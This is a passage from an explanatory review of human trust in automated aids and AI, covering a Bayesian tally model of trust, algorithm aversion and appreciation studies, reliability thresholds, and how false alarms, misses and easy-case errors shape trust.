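Each success adds a fixed amount to a, and each failure adds a fixed amount to b. The two amounts can differ, and both can vary from person to person. The starting values of a and b reflect what the user expects before trying the system, and larger values mean firmer expectations. A user who starts with a = 80 and b = 20 initially trusts the system as much as one who starts with a = 8 and b = 2, but the first user's trust changes more slowly.

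Suppose a user starts with a = 8 and b = 2, so trust is 8/10, or 0.80. Suppose also that each success adds 1 to a and each failure adds 3 to b. These weights are only illustrative. Nine successes in a row raise trust to 17/19, or 0.89. One failure then lowers it to 17/22, or 0.77, which is below where it started. It takes 26 more successes to bring trust back to 0.89.

If the system goes on working at a constant reliability, trust settles down. After many trials with a system that is 90% reliable, the starting values hardly matter. Every 100 trials add about 90 to a and 30 to b, so trust approaches 90/120, or 0.75. In general, it settles at

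r × s ÷ (r × s + (1 − r) × f)

where r is the system's reliability, s is the weight of a success and f is the weight of a failure. With equal weights, trust would settle at 0.90, the same as the system's reliability. Someone who gives failures three times the weight will go on trusting the system less than that however long they use it.

Each new result also changes trust less as experience accumulates. The first failure in the example lowered trust by 12 percentage points. After 100 trials with 90 successes and 10 failures, trust is 98/130, or about 0.75, and one more failure lowers it by less than two points. This fits research by Nesset and colleagues, cited in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), in which a robot's first failure lowered trust more than later ones did.

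The model can also explain why trust sometimes grows even though a system keeps making mistakes. A sceptical user whose trust starts at 0.50 would gradually trust the 90% reliable system more, because its record is better than they expected, even with the heavy penalty for failures. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* also cites an experiment by Alzahrani and colleagues in which people's trust in a small humanoid robot rose over several sessions while its error rate stayed the same.

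### Does the model fit what people do?

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who worked with four simulated drones. The drones looked for threats and were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Participants steered the drones and checked their images, and rated their trust in them after each of 100 trials.

Guo and Yang tested the Beta model on each of the 39 people in turn, using the other 38 to estimate typical starting values and weights. They fitted the model to the person's first ten ratings, then predicted the rest, correcting the model with one actual rating in every ten. The typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for the kind of equation that Lee and Moray had used and 0.139 for a third model, Optimo. Guo and Yang had simplified the other two models to use only the drones' record of successes and failures, so those models might do better in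 their full form. The Beta model was also accurate partly because of the regular corrections, and its error rose to 0.085 when it received an actual rating only every 25 trials.

The model didn't fit everyone. Guo and Yang sorted the participants into three types, which an average trust curve would hide. "Bayesian decision makers" followed the expected pattern: their trust responded to the drones' performance and then settled. "Oscillators" had trust that swung up and down throughout, and "disbelievers" reported very low trust whatever the drones did. Four of the 39 participants almost always gave ratings near the bottom of the scale.

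For most participants, the best-fitting weight was larger for failures than for successes. This agrees with the usual view that people overreact to a machine's mistakes, but part of the apparent overreaction is arithmetic, because trust that is already high has more room to fall than to rise. If a user starts with 8 for successes and 2 for failures and gives each new success or failure equal weight, one success raises trust from 0.80 to 0.82. One failure lowers it to 0.73, a change four times as large.

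This matters for the memory experiment, in which a failure changed trust 2.6 or 3.1 times as much as a comparable success. Average trust across the three groups ended at about 71 out of 100. At that level, someone who weighed successes and failures equally would lose about 2.4 times as much trust after a failure as they would gain after a success. On this rough calculation, the participants gave failures a little extra weight, but much less than the raw changes suggest.

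The levels at which their trust ended point in the same direction:

| Reliability of the aid | Settling point if failures count three times as much | Settling point if both count equally | Average trust after 40 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 80% | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 90% | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

The actual figures lie between the two sets of predictions. They fit a model in which a failure counts about 1.4 to 2 times as much as a success, so the 3 in the worked example is probably too high for this task. The estimate assumes that trust had settled after 40 trials. It also treats a rating of 80 out of 100 as a belief that the aid is right 80% of the time, which participants may not have meant.

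In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), average trust in a construction robot that delivered materials started at 65.3 out of 100, rose to 76.5 after a successful delivery and then fell to 57.0 after a failure. The Beta model reproduces all three averages with a failure weight only 1.06 times the success weight, so a drop of 19.5 points after a gain of 11.2 need not mean a strong bias against failure. The participants had almost no experience of the robot, so any result would have changed their trust a lot, and the earlier success had left their trust with further to fall. The robot also displayed a happy face after its success, which may have added to the gain.

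The model also predicts that a failure lowers trust more when trust is high than when it is low. With the example's weights, a failure after 20 trials would lower trust by about 6 points in the 90% group of the memory experiment and by about 3.5 points in the 70% group. Yang and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups. This is only weak evidence against the model, because an experiment with 75 people divided among three groups could have missed a real difference.

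A model can also estimate trust from what people do. Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, had participants either send out a delivery robot on its own or control it by hand while they did a second task. The team treated trust as a hidden state and estimated it from the participants' choices, the robot's results and what the robot communicated after a failure, such as an explanation or apology. The estimates closely matched the trust that participants reported. A robot could use such estimates to track a user's trust without interrupting the work with questions.

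### When the system gets better or worse

Guo and Yang assumed that a system's reliability stays the same and that users find out immediately whether it succeeded. Many real systems violate both assumptions. A program that learns from new data may improve for months, and a doctor may wait just as long to find out whether a diagnosis was right.

In 2024, a Canadian team reported two online experiments with an aid whose reliability changed. Participants saw a picture made of blue and orange squares for 1.2 seconds and had to say which colour covered more of it. The task was hard because the split was 51 to 49. The aid gave its recommendation before the picture appeared. Participants completed 300 trials in six blocks of 50 and rated their trust every ten trials.

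In the first experiment, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points for 53 people, and fell from 100% to 50% for another 45. In the falling group, trust stayed high at first and then declined. In the rising group, trust declined from block to block even though the aid was improving. It didn't rise even in the last block, when the aid was never wrong.

In the second experiment, the aid's reliability rose from 70% to 100% by the fourth block and then stayed there. This time trust rose over the first four blocks and levelled off. The researchers concluded that a system which will improve with use should already be reasonably reliable when people first use it.

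The Beta model is wrong about the rising group. With the weights from the example, it predicts that this group's trust would fall to 0.30 during the first block, when the aid was no better than chance, and then rise to 0.51. It predicts that the falling group's trust would drop from 0.97 after the first block to the same 0.51, because both groups saw 225 successes and 75 failures and the model ignores their order.

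Some modellers give more weight to recent results, but this would make the prediction for the rising group worse. *Iterative Recommendations based on Monte Carlo Sampling and Trust Estimation* (2025) models drivers who receive route advice. It assumes a weighted average that favours recent experience, on the grounds that people are known to depart from Bayesian updating. A simple rule of this kind might move trust a tenth of the way towards 1 after each success and a tenth of the way towards 0 after each failure. The last 20 trials would then account for about 88% of a person's trust. Under this rule, the rising group should have trusted the aid almost completely after 50 successes in a row.

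The researchers suggest that the aid performed so badly in the early blocks that participants dismissed it or stopped paying attention to its advice. If so, first impressions matter more than either rule implies. But the participants' accuracy rose along with the aid's, which suggests they still followed its advice some of the time.

They may also have been unable to see the improvement. Nobody told them whether their answers or the aid's were right, so they could judge the aid only against their own impression of a picture that was almost evenly split. In the first block, people with the 70% reliable aid trusted it less than people in the earlier experiment had trusted the 50% reliable one, which would be odd if they could tell good advice from bad. But the group whose aid became less reliable did lose trust in it, so participants must have noticed something. The experiment shows that trust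 does not always rise when an aid improves, but an experiment with feedback after every trial would be a better test of why.

Some people may not revise their opinion. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes whether repeated evidence about an AI system changes a user's reported beliefs from how far those beliefs move when they do change. Most of the models above assume that every success or failure changes everyone's trust at least a little. Guo and Yang's disbelievers watched the drones for 100 trials and hardly changed their ratings, which suggests that this assumption is wrong for a minority of users.

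## Are machines judged more harshly than people for the same errors?

Errors lower people's trust in a machine. A long-standing theory holds that people forgive a colleague for mistakes that would make them give up on a machine. If that is right, a machine has to perform better than a person to earn the same trust. Experiments have both supported and contradicted the theory, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in whom they compared the machine with.

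### The expectation of a perfect machine

Madhavan and Wiegmann (2007), in *Similarities and differences between human–human and human–automation trust*, explain the reasoning behind the theory. People know from their own mistakes that humans are fallible, but they expect machines to be almost perfect, an expectation Mary Dzindolet's team had earlier named the "perfect automation schema". So they trust a new automated aid more than a new human adviser. But when the aid makes an error, it falls further short of their expectations than a person who makes the same error, so they lose more trust in it and begin to discount its advice.

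If people lose more trust in a machine than in a person after the same error, that alone doesn't show a double standard, and they may still trust the machine more. In the model that treats trust as a tally of successes and failures, suppose a user starts with 9.5 successes and 0.5 failures for a machine, so trust is 0.95, and with 7.5 and 2.5 for a colleague, so trust is 0.75. Each then makes one error, which adds 1 to the failures. Trust in the machine falls by 0.09 to 0.86, and trust in the colleague falls by 0.07 to 0.68. Trust in the machine falls further only because it started higher. The machine's error would have to count about four times as much as the colleague's to bring trust in the machine down to the colleague's level.

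Some people may give a machine's error that much weight because they believe a machine either works or doesn't. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes a questionnaire that measures this all-or-none belief separately from high expectations of automation. Scores on the two are weakly correlated, and only the all-or-none belief significantly predicted how much trust people lost after errors. This result fits poorly with Madhavan and Wiegmann's argument that high expectations cause the loss of trust.

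### Expert and novice advisers

Madhavan and Wiegmann ran a companion experiment, described in Madhavan's doctoral thesis, *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability on Operators' Utilization* (2005). Participants screened airline luggage with help from an adviser presented as either a person or an automated aid, and as either an expert or a novice. The advice was either highly accurate or less accurate.

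Participants depended more on the "novice" machine than on the "novice" person. With "expert" advisers, errors reversed this preference, and use of the machine dropped significantly compared with use of the person. This fits the theory well, since people presumably expect the most from an expert machine and so have the most reason to be disappointed by its errors.

The trust ratings fit the theory less well. Participants always said they trusted the automation more than the humans, even when its errors had made them less willing to follow it. According to the theory, people discount a machine's advice because they have lost trust in it, so the machine whose errors reduced reliance most should also have had lower ratings. The errors may have changed something the ratings didn't capture, such as how carefully participants checked the expert machine's advice.

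An "expert" label doesn't always backfire when the machine makes errors. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (Spain and Bliss, 2009), 41 students looked for enemy targets in simulated radar images, each shown for one second. Half used an aid called the "Super Contrast Detector", supposedly an advanced system with excellent test scores. The others used the "Contrast Detector", supposedly obsolete. The aid gave false alarms, and students learned after every image whether their own answer was right.

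When the images were poor and the aid was 75% confident that a target was present, students whose aid was labelled an "expert" reported a target 20.3 times out of 24, compared with 17.8 times for those with a "novice". When the aid was 50% confident, they reported one 15.7 and 12.8 times, respectively. The label made no significant difference when the images were clear. On poor images, students with the expert aid also raised more false alarms of their own, at least when the aid was 50% confident (68% against 58%). They seem to have given the expert too much credit rather than too little, although Spain and Bliss did not test a human adviser for comparison.

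### What people do after seeing an algorithm fail

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students judged whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also indicated whether a soldier was present. Students initially considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the experimenters had explained why the aid might err.

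The explanation supports the theory's account of the problem, because an error that people expect doesn't violate their expectations. But it also increased trust and reliance when the aid didn't deserve them, so such explanations can make people excuse a poor system as easily as a good one. These studies show that errors damage trust in machines, but they can't show that people judge machines more harshly than humans, because they don't include a human adviser who also makes errors.

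Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, compared machines with people in five studies with 2,367 participants. Three studies involved using application data to predict how well MBA students had done, and two involved predicting how US states ranked by number of departing air passengers. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data. Participants chose whether the model's forecasts or a human's would determine their cash bonus. The human was the participant in four studies and a stranger in the other.

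In four of the studies, Dietvorst and colleagues varied what participants saw before they chose. Some saw 10 or 15 of the model's forecasts with the correct answers, some saw the human's forecasts, some saw both and some saw neither. In all four studies the model was more accurate than the humans, whose average error was 15–29% larger in forecasts about MBA students and 90–97% larger in forecasts about air passengers.

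In all four studies, participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it, while seeing the human's results didn't significantly reduce bets on the human. Across all five studies, 83% of the participants who saw both sets of results saw the model do better. Even those who saw the model do better bet on it less often than people who hadn't seen its results, though in the smaller air-passenger study this difference could have been due to chance.

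Dietvorst and colleagues called this behaviour algorithm aversion. It can be fairly mild. In the larger air-passenger study, some participants thought the model was more likely than they were to make perfect forecasts. Among them, 63% of those who hadn't seen the model's results bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

Participants also rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 to 5. The table compares ratings from people who had seen no forecasts with ratings from people who had seen only that forecaster's.

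| Study | Model, unseen | Model, seen | Human, unseen | Human, seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBA students, model or oneself | 3.04 | 2.49 | 2.70 | 2.47 |
| Air passengers, smaller study | 3.40 | 3.34 | 2.85 | 2.90 |
| Air passengers, larger study | 3.75 | 3.34 | 2.92 | 2.78 |
| MBA students, model or a stranger | 3.30 | 2.86 | 3.11 | 2.79 |

In every row, confidence in the model fell more than confidence in the human. But it also started higher, and in both air-passenger studies it remained higher after the errors. Excluding the smaller air-passenger study, the difference between the two falls was smallest when the human was a stranger, at 0.44 for the model and 0.32 for the human. People may therefore be lenient mainly towards themselves. They already have years of experience of their own judgement, so they learn little from a few more mistakes.

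Another measure shows no double standard. In the larger air-passenger study, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to get 30.4 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to get 16.7. The true figures were 6.0 and 2.2. Expectations were about half as high among people who had seen results. Those who had seen the model's results expected it to get 15.2 right, and those who had seen their own expected to get 8.4.

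Lower confidence doesn't fully explain the bets either. Among participants who were equally confident in the model and the human, most bet on the human, especially if they had seen the model perform. This may be because participants thought humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who believes this could reasonably expect a person, but not a model, to improve after an error. Control may matter too, since *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports that people will use imperfect algorithms if they can modify them even slightly.

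### When people prefer the algorithm

Many later papers cited *Algorithm Aversion* as evidence that people distrust algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite when they gave people identical advice and changed only its supposed source. They measured how much weight people gave the advice on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What participants estimated | Participants | Weight on algorithm's advice | Weight on people's advice |
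|---|---|---|---|
| A person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| The chart position of songs | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How attracted one stranger would be to another | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| A person's weight, with advice from one other participant or an algorithm | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The advice in the first three experiments was an average of many people's estimates, so both labels were truthful. In another condition of the weight experiment, participants could choose their adviser, and 39 of 52 chose the algorithm. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers in the field to predict the results for romantic attraction. On average, the researchers wrongly expected people to give more weight to human advice.

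Logg and colleagues reused the air-passenger task from *Algorithm Aversion* with 403 new participants, who saw no past results. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% based their bonus on the algorithm, but this fell to 66% when the alternative was their own estimate. Seventy national security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source. Because they ignored good advice from the algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of laypeople who received the same advice.

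People who refuse to follow an algorithm may therefore be confident in themselves rather than have a low opinion of machines. Merritt, Sinha and colleagues found a similar pattern in an X-ray screening task (*Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*). Participants received advice at the same time from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person, and often failed to use good advice from both.

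### The same errors under different labels

The cleanest test of the theory is to give people the same advice, errors included, and change only who they are told it comes from. *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* (Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, 2024) did this online with a simulated medical X-ray task, telling participants that their adviser was an AI, a human expert or a human novice. The advice was perfect at first, then included errors, then became perfect again.

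People trusted the expert most, the AI next and the novice least, and their estimates of reliability followed the same order. Trust in all three rose, fell after the errors and recovered, and the amount of forgiveness didn't differ among them. Rieger and colleagues concluded that people have an *imperfect* automation schema. A later glossary entry, *Imperfect Automation Schema*, by Rieger, Manzey and colleagues, defines it as trust that changes in the same way after failures by humans and AI but is always lower for AI than for human experts.

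Three experiments published in 2022, with 823 participants in total, had produced similar results. Participants decided on loans, assessed X-rays or estimated how reactive the containers in a chemical plant were. Their adviser was supposedly a human expert, an AI or a conventional decision support system, and half the participants saw it make one obvious error.

| Task | Average trust in human expert | In AI | In conventional system |
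|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 84.7 | 76.4 | 78.3 |
| X-rays | 82.6 | 65.7 | 69.6 |
| Chemical plant | 78.8 | 66.8 | 67.1 |

In the X-ray and chemical-plant tasks, the error lowered trust, but there was no sign that people were more lenient towards the human than towards the machine. Participants didn't seem to expect perfection. In the loan task, those whose adviser was always right estimated its reliability at 86%, and it made no difference whether they thought the adviser was a human or a machine.

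These results are hard to reconcile with Madhavan and Wiegmann's argument. Participants didn't trust the machine more than the human expert at first, and they didn't lose more trust in it after an error. The experiments could have missed a small difference in forgiveness, and some participants may not have believed that the advice on their screen came from a human expert. Even so, these experiments are probably better evidence than *Algorithm Aversion* on whether people have a double standard for the same error, because they hold the errors constant and *Algorithm Aversion* doesn't. *Algorithm Aversion* is better evidence on the practical question of whether people will give up a superior machine after watching it fail.

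### Why the findings conflict

Findings of algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation seem to conflict mostly because only some studies let participants see the algorithm make errors. Logg and colleagues never showed participants how accurate the algorithm had been. Participants in *Algorithm Aversion* who hadn't seen the model perform either preferred it or were roughly indifferent, which is broadly what Logg and colleagues found. But seeing errors can't explain the newer results, because people trusted the human expert more than the AI even when neither had made a mistake.

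Whether the human is an expert explains these results better. People preferred algorithms to ordinary participants in Logg and colleagues' research, but preferred an expert to AI in the 2022 experiments. Rieger and colleagues found both preferences in a single experiment that included experts and non-experts. A meta-analysis of 440 effect sizes from 172 studies, with about 76,000 participants, shows the same pattern. People responded less favourably to AI than to human experts (d = −0.27), but there was no difference between AI and non-experts (d = 0.01).

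The overall average in that meta-analysis was −0.21, a small preference for humans, but about four in five of its comparisons used an expert. The preference was similar when the AI performed as well as the human (−0.23). It more than doubled when the AI performed worse (−0.53) and was not distinguishable from zero when the AI performed better (−0.11).

In *Who's the real expert here?*, participants chose a route for a military convoy with advice from a human and a machine. They were biased towards trusting the human, and the bias reversed only when the machine had much more expertise. An exception is a study reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, in which radiologists and other physicians rated chest X-ray advice from an AI above advice from a human expert. Physicians can judge the quality of such advice for themselves, unlike most participants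 in a simulated X-ray task.

Whether a task is objective or subjective seems to make little difference. People preferred algorithmic advice for songs and romantic attraction as well as for body weight. They preferred the human expert for loans, X-rays and chemicals. The meta-analysis found no significant difference between objective tasks (−0.19) and subjective ones (−0.26).

Risk may have some effect, but the evidence is mixed. In *In Automation We Trust?* (2016), Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn gave 126 students conflicting advice about a convoy route from an automated map and a video of an intelligence officer. Students who thought the situation was riskier trusted the officer more, but did not differ in their trust in the map. In an earlier experiment, 40 people relied more on the automation when risk was high. Pearson and colleagues also mention a real case with much higher stakes, the 2002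 collision of a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane. Automated systems on the planes had told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the pilot who should have climbed followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend.

Attitudes may also have changed over time. In the meta-analysis, the average preference for humans was −0.42 in studies from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 in studies from 2020 onwards. The newer studies found no preference for humans when they measured what people thought of an AI, rather than how they felt about it or whether they would use it. The latest of these studies came out in 2023, so most of them provide little evidence about people who use chatbots every day. The trend also doesn't explain why people initially trusted the automated aids of the early 2000s so much, or why AI still ranked below a human expert in the 2024 X-ray experiment.

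More recent work hasn't settled on either aversion or appreciation. *In Praise of Computation* (2025) reports that people were about equally divided when they had a simple choice between a human and an algorithm in a variety of settings. Many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others didn't change their minds. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) still suggests the perfect automation schema as a reason people underestimate the reliability of imperfect aids. That can't be the whole explanation, because participants in the loan experiment underestimated advisers that had made no errors.

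## How many errors are too many, and which kinds cost the most trust?

An aid can be useful without being perfect. Most people leave a spell-checker on even though it flags some correctly spelled names. But an aid that makes enough errors will leave its users worse off than if they had worked alone. Designers most often cite a threshold of about 70% reliability, below which an aid stops helping.

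### Where the 70% figure comes from

Wickens and Dixon (2007) based this estimate on 16 studies that compared people working with an imperfect aid to people working without one. Users in these studies could always see the raw information themselves, and they knew the aid made errors. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) explain the method in *Separation Management*, a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration.

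Wickens and Dixon scored each of the studies' 35 comparisons as 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened performance, and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few comparisons scored 2 or −2 because one aid did significantly better or worse than another that had already scored 1 or −1. Wickens and Dixon then fitted a straight line to the scores against reliability. The line crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

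Scores like these are crude, because a trivial improvement in a large study can earn a 1 while a big improvement in a small study earns a 0. Rein and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with standardised differences (d), using 34 comparisons from 12 studies, most of which Wickens and Dixon had also used. Their line was:

d = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

The regression predicts no benefit from an aid that is 65% reliable, a large benefit at 80% (d of about 1.0) and some harm at 60% (about −0.4). The two estimates of the threshold are close, but the newer one has a confidence interval from 39% to 72%, and reliability explained only 24% of the variation in how much the aids helped.

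There is also little evidence that imperfect aids do harm. Only two of the 12 studies included any result in which people did worse with the aid, and both came from the same research group and used similar flight simulations. Without those two studies, Rein and colleagues could not have estimated a threshold. The 70% figure is best treated as a rough average over a small and mixed set of experiments, not as a pass-or-fail standard for aids.

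### Why the threshold moves

Individual results vary widely around the average. In one visual search task, an aid that was only 67% reliable greatly improved performance (d of about 3). Certified air traffic controllers barely benefited from an aid of the same reliability (0.07). In a simulated drone mission, even an 80% reliable aid didn't help (−0.33 on one measure and −0.02 on another). The people in the search task had nothing else to do, while the drone operators had several tasks to do at once.

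An aid can make its users worse off even though they could ignore it, because dealing with it takes time and attention, and people also follow bad advice. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a 2007 paper on cockpit displays, notes that people may keep depending on an aid when its reliability drops below about 75%, even if they would do better without it.

The threshold must also depend on how good people are at the task. Suppose one baggage screener is right 60% of the time on her own and another is right 90% of the time. If both always follow an aid that is 70% reliable, the first improves by 10 points and the second gets 20 points worse. The second screener could still benefit, but only if she reserves the aid for cases where she is unsure.

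An aid well above the 70% line can still be nearly useless to people who are almost as accurate as it is. In an experiment published in 2014, sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of numbers, half of which contained one. They worked with and without an aid that was right about 81% or 92% of the time, depending on the group. The students' percentages below are rough conversions from the reported sensitivity scores and assume that students leaned towards neither answer. After some practice, students with the weaker aid were right about 76% of the time without it and 77% with it. Students with the stronger aid improved from about 72% to 88%, but they would have reached 92% by copying it.

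### Why users may reasonably ignore an accurate alarm

Like the engine warning system described earlier, an accurate security system will raise mostly false alarms if threats are rare. Suppose it catches 95% of threats and clears 95% of harmless cases. In 1,000 cases with 20 real threats, it raises 68 alarms, of which 19 (28%) are true.

The same system would look very different elsewhere:

| Threats per 1,000 cases | Alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
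|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 475 | 95% |
| 100 | 140 | 95 | 68% |
| 20 | 68 | 19 | 28% |
| 1 | 51 | 1 | 2% |

The system is 95% accurate in every row. Many laboratory experiments resemble the top row, because researchers need many threats to collect enough data in an hour. Real security work is more like the bottom row, so people who trust a system in the laboratory may have good reason to ignore it at work.

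Whether it makes sense to ignore the alarms depends on how harmful a missed threat is and how much trouble it is to respond. With 20 threats in 1,000 cases, a user who responds to every alarm makes 68 responses to catch 19 threats, or about 3.6 responses per threat caught. That is worthwhile if missing a threat is more than 3.6 times as bad as responding to an alarm. This is clearly true if the threat is a bomb and the response is to open a bag, but it may not be if a nurse has to leave one patient to check a loose sensor on another.

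The user's own ability to spot threats matters too. Imagine a guard who would notice 90% of the threats without help and never mistakes a harmless case for a threat. If an alarm sounds and she sees nothing wrong, the chance of a real threat drops from 28% to about 4%. She would have spotted about 17 of the 19 real threats herself, which leaves about 2 among the roughly 51 alarms where she sees nothing wrong. (This assumes that her misses are independent of the system's.) A skilled user who sees nothing wrong therefore has more reason than a novice to dismiss the same alarm.

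The alarms are still informative. An alarm raises the chance of a threat from 2% to 28%, and silence lowers it to about 0.1%. In one of the visual search experiments that Rein and colleagues analysed, only 23% of the aid's alarms were true, but the aid improved performance significantly. Across all the studies, they found no reliable link between the share of alarms that were true and how much an aid helped.

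People are also less likely to ignore alarms they can check. In four experiments from 2014, participants ran a simulated chemical plant while doing another task. When few alarms were true, participants who couldn't check them ignored many. Those who could look at the underlying data ignored far fewer, though they ignored more when the other task became harder.

Rein and colleagues had to measure reliability for a rare event, conflicts between aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration wanted to know whether a program that predicts these conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead was accurate enough to show to more controllers. The program's reliability was above 72% when they gave it credit for all the harmless pairs of aircraft it had correctly not flagged, and below 39% when they gave it no credit for them. The program could therefore pass or fail the 70% test depending on how many of those pairs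 they counted.

### False alarms and misses

In the early 2000s, Joachim Meyer proposed that false alarms and misses would affect different behaviours. Compliance, or acting on an alarm, would depend on how often the alarms are true. Reliance on silence, or doing nothing because there is no alarm, would depend on how often the silences are right. False alarms would therefore make people respond slowly to alarms or ignore them, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. Misses would make people keep watching the equipment themselves, but they would still respond quickly when an alarm sounds.

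A sensible user would behave this way. A smoke detector that goes off whenever someone makes toast is annoying, but its false alarms give the owner no reason to fear that it will stay silent in a fire.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested the prediction with 32 students in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, a technical report that became a journal article in 2007. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while they watched a gauge for failures. The safe range, for instance 5,500 plus or minus 800, changed every 30 seconds, so reading the gauge took mental arithmetic. A failure occurred in half of the 80 trials.

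One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had aids that were right in 60% of trials. One aid caught all 40 failures but raised 32 false alarms, while the other raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40. The students knew which kind of error to expect. The last column of the table shows how well they told failures from normal readings; higher scores are better.

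| Aid | Time to report a failure (seconds) | Time to report a failure after a true alarm (seconds) | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | – | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 0.42 | 0.41 | 3.20 |
| Prone to misses | 0.88 | 0.37 | 2.61 |
| Prone to false alarms | 1.91 | 1.69 | 2.04 |

Misses had the effect that Meyer predicted. Students with the miss-prone aid responded to its alarms as quickly as students with the perfect aid did, but they accepted its silence less often, even when the silence was correct.

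False alarms did more damage than predicted. Students whose aid gave false alarms took about four times as long to respond to true alarms as those with the perfect aid, probably because they checked the gauge first. They also tracked the target worse, even in trials where no alarm sounded. Their aid never missed a failure, so they had no need to watch the gauge when the alarm was silent. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms reduce both compliance with alarms and reliance on silence.

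The students may also have tracked poorly because they were preparing to check the gauge. The false-alarm-prone aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, so at the start of each trial they could be 90% sure that they would soon have to check it. It would have been reasonable to work out the safe range in advance, even if that made their tracking somewhat worse. Dixon and colleagues considered a similar explanation but doubted it, because students who had prepared should have responded faster, and these students were slower. The groups were also very small, with at most eight students each.

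Dixon and colleagues also suggested that false alarms do more harm because people notice them more. A false alarm is obvious as soon as someone looks at the gauge, while a miss may be noticed much later or never. A user who keeps noticing errors may decide that the whole system is poor, rather than judging its alarms and its silences separately.

The experiment with blurred digits tested this idea by making both kinds of error equally visible. The aid showed a red or green label with every image, and students learned after each answer whether they had been right. When 95% of the red labels were correct, students relied on the green ones. When only 75% of the red labels were correct, they showed no significant reliance on the green ones, even though the green labels were right 90% of the time in both groups. Changing the accuracy of the green labels had no detectable effect on how students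 responded to the red ones. False alarms therefore seem to have some effect on how much people rely on the absence of an alarm, even when misses are just as easy to see.

A newer experiment fits Meyer's original prediction better. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, had 68 people monitor simulated drones with a collision avoidance aid that was prone to either misses or false alarms. They made the two kinds of error equally noticeable. Both lowered trust by a similar amount, but people complied more with the miss-prone aid's alarms and relied more on the false-alarm-prone aid when it was silent.

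This result doesn't rule out the wider damage that Dixon and colleagues reported, because comparing two faulty aids only shows which kind of error hurts each behaviour more. False alarms could still make users rely a little less on the aid's silence. The result does show that two systems can get the same trust rating even if users ignore the alarms from one and constantly watch the equipment when using the other.

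People may react more strongly to each additional miss than to each additional false alarm, which qualifies the common advice that false alarms are worse. In a 2010 experiment, compliance with alarms fell by about 25% when the share of true alarms dropped from 90% to 70%. Reliance on silence fell by about as much when the share of correct silences dropped only from 98% to 93%. This may be because people are more afraid of overlooking a real problem than of responding to a false one. False alarms may still do more damage in practice because there are so many of them when real problems are rare.

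Errors can also harm trust in other machines nearby. In a master's thesis, *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, Jackson (2026) asked people to monitor two drones at once. When one drone was unreliable, people trusted and used the other one less, even though it was perfectly reliable. In Muir and Moray's milk plant study, distrust of one component did not spread to the others. The difference may be that two similar drones seem more likely than a pump and a heater to come from the same maker, so a fault in one would be better evidence about the other.

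### Errors on cases that people find easy

People also lose more trust in an aid when it fails on cases that look easy. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) ran two studies in which people used an automated aid to find targets. In the first, the aid missed targets either only on easy trials or only on difficult ones. In the second, it made errors either only on difficult trials or on both difficult and easy ones, and the easy errors were either misses or false alarms. In both studies, people who had seen the aid fail on easy trials trusted it less, disagreed with it more on difficult trials, and performed worse overall. Misses and false alarms on easy trials had similar effects.

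Users can be right to lose more trust after an error on an easy case than after one on a hard case. Suppose a user thinks an aid is equally likely to be good or poor. A good aid is right on 99% of easy cases and 80% of hard ones, while a poor aid is right on 80% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones. An error on a hard case is twice as likely to come from a poor aid, so the user's confidence that the aid is good should fall from 50% to 33%. An error on an easy case is 20 times as likely to come from a poor aid, so that confidence should fall from 50% to about 5%.

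People can also spot an aid's errors more readily on easy cases, because they are more likely to know the right answer. On a hard case, they may never find out whether the aid was right.

An error on an easy case is stronger evidence of a poor aid only if what is easy for a person is also easy for the machine. If a good aid were right 90% of the time and a poor one 70%, whatever the difficulty, an error on an easy case would be no stronger evidence than an error on a hard one. Modern AI is sometimes like this. In laboratory experiments reported in *Human Learning about AI* (2024), ChatGPT's performance on maths problems had no correlation with how hard people found them. Participants still relied heavily on human difficulty to predict which problems it would solve, even after they had seen many of its results. This can lead people to use an AI system too much as well as too little, because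 someone who sees it solve a hard problem will assume it can be trusted with easy ones.

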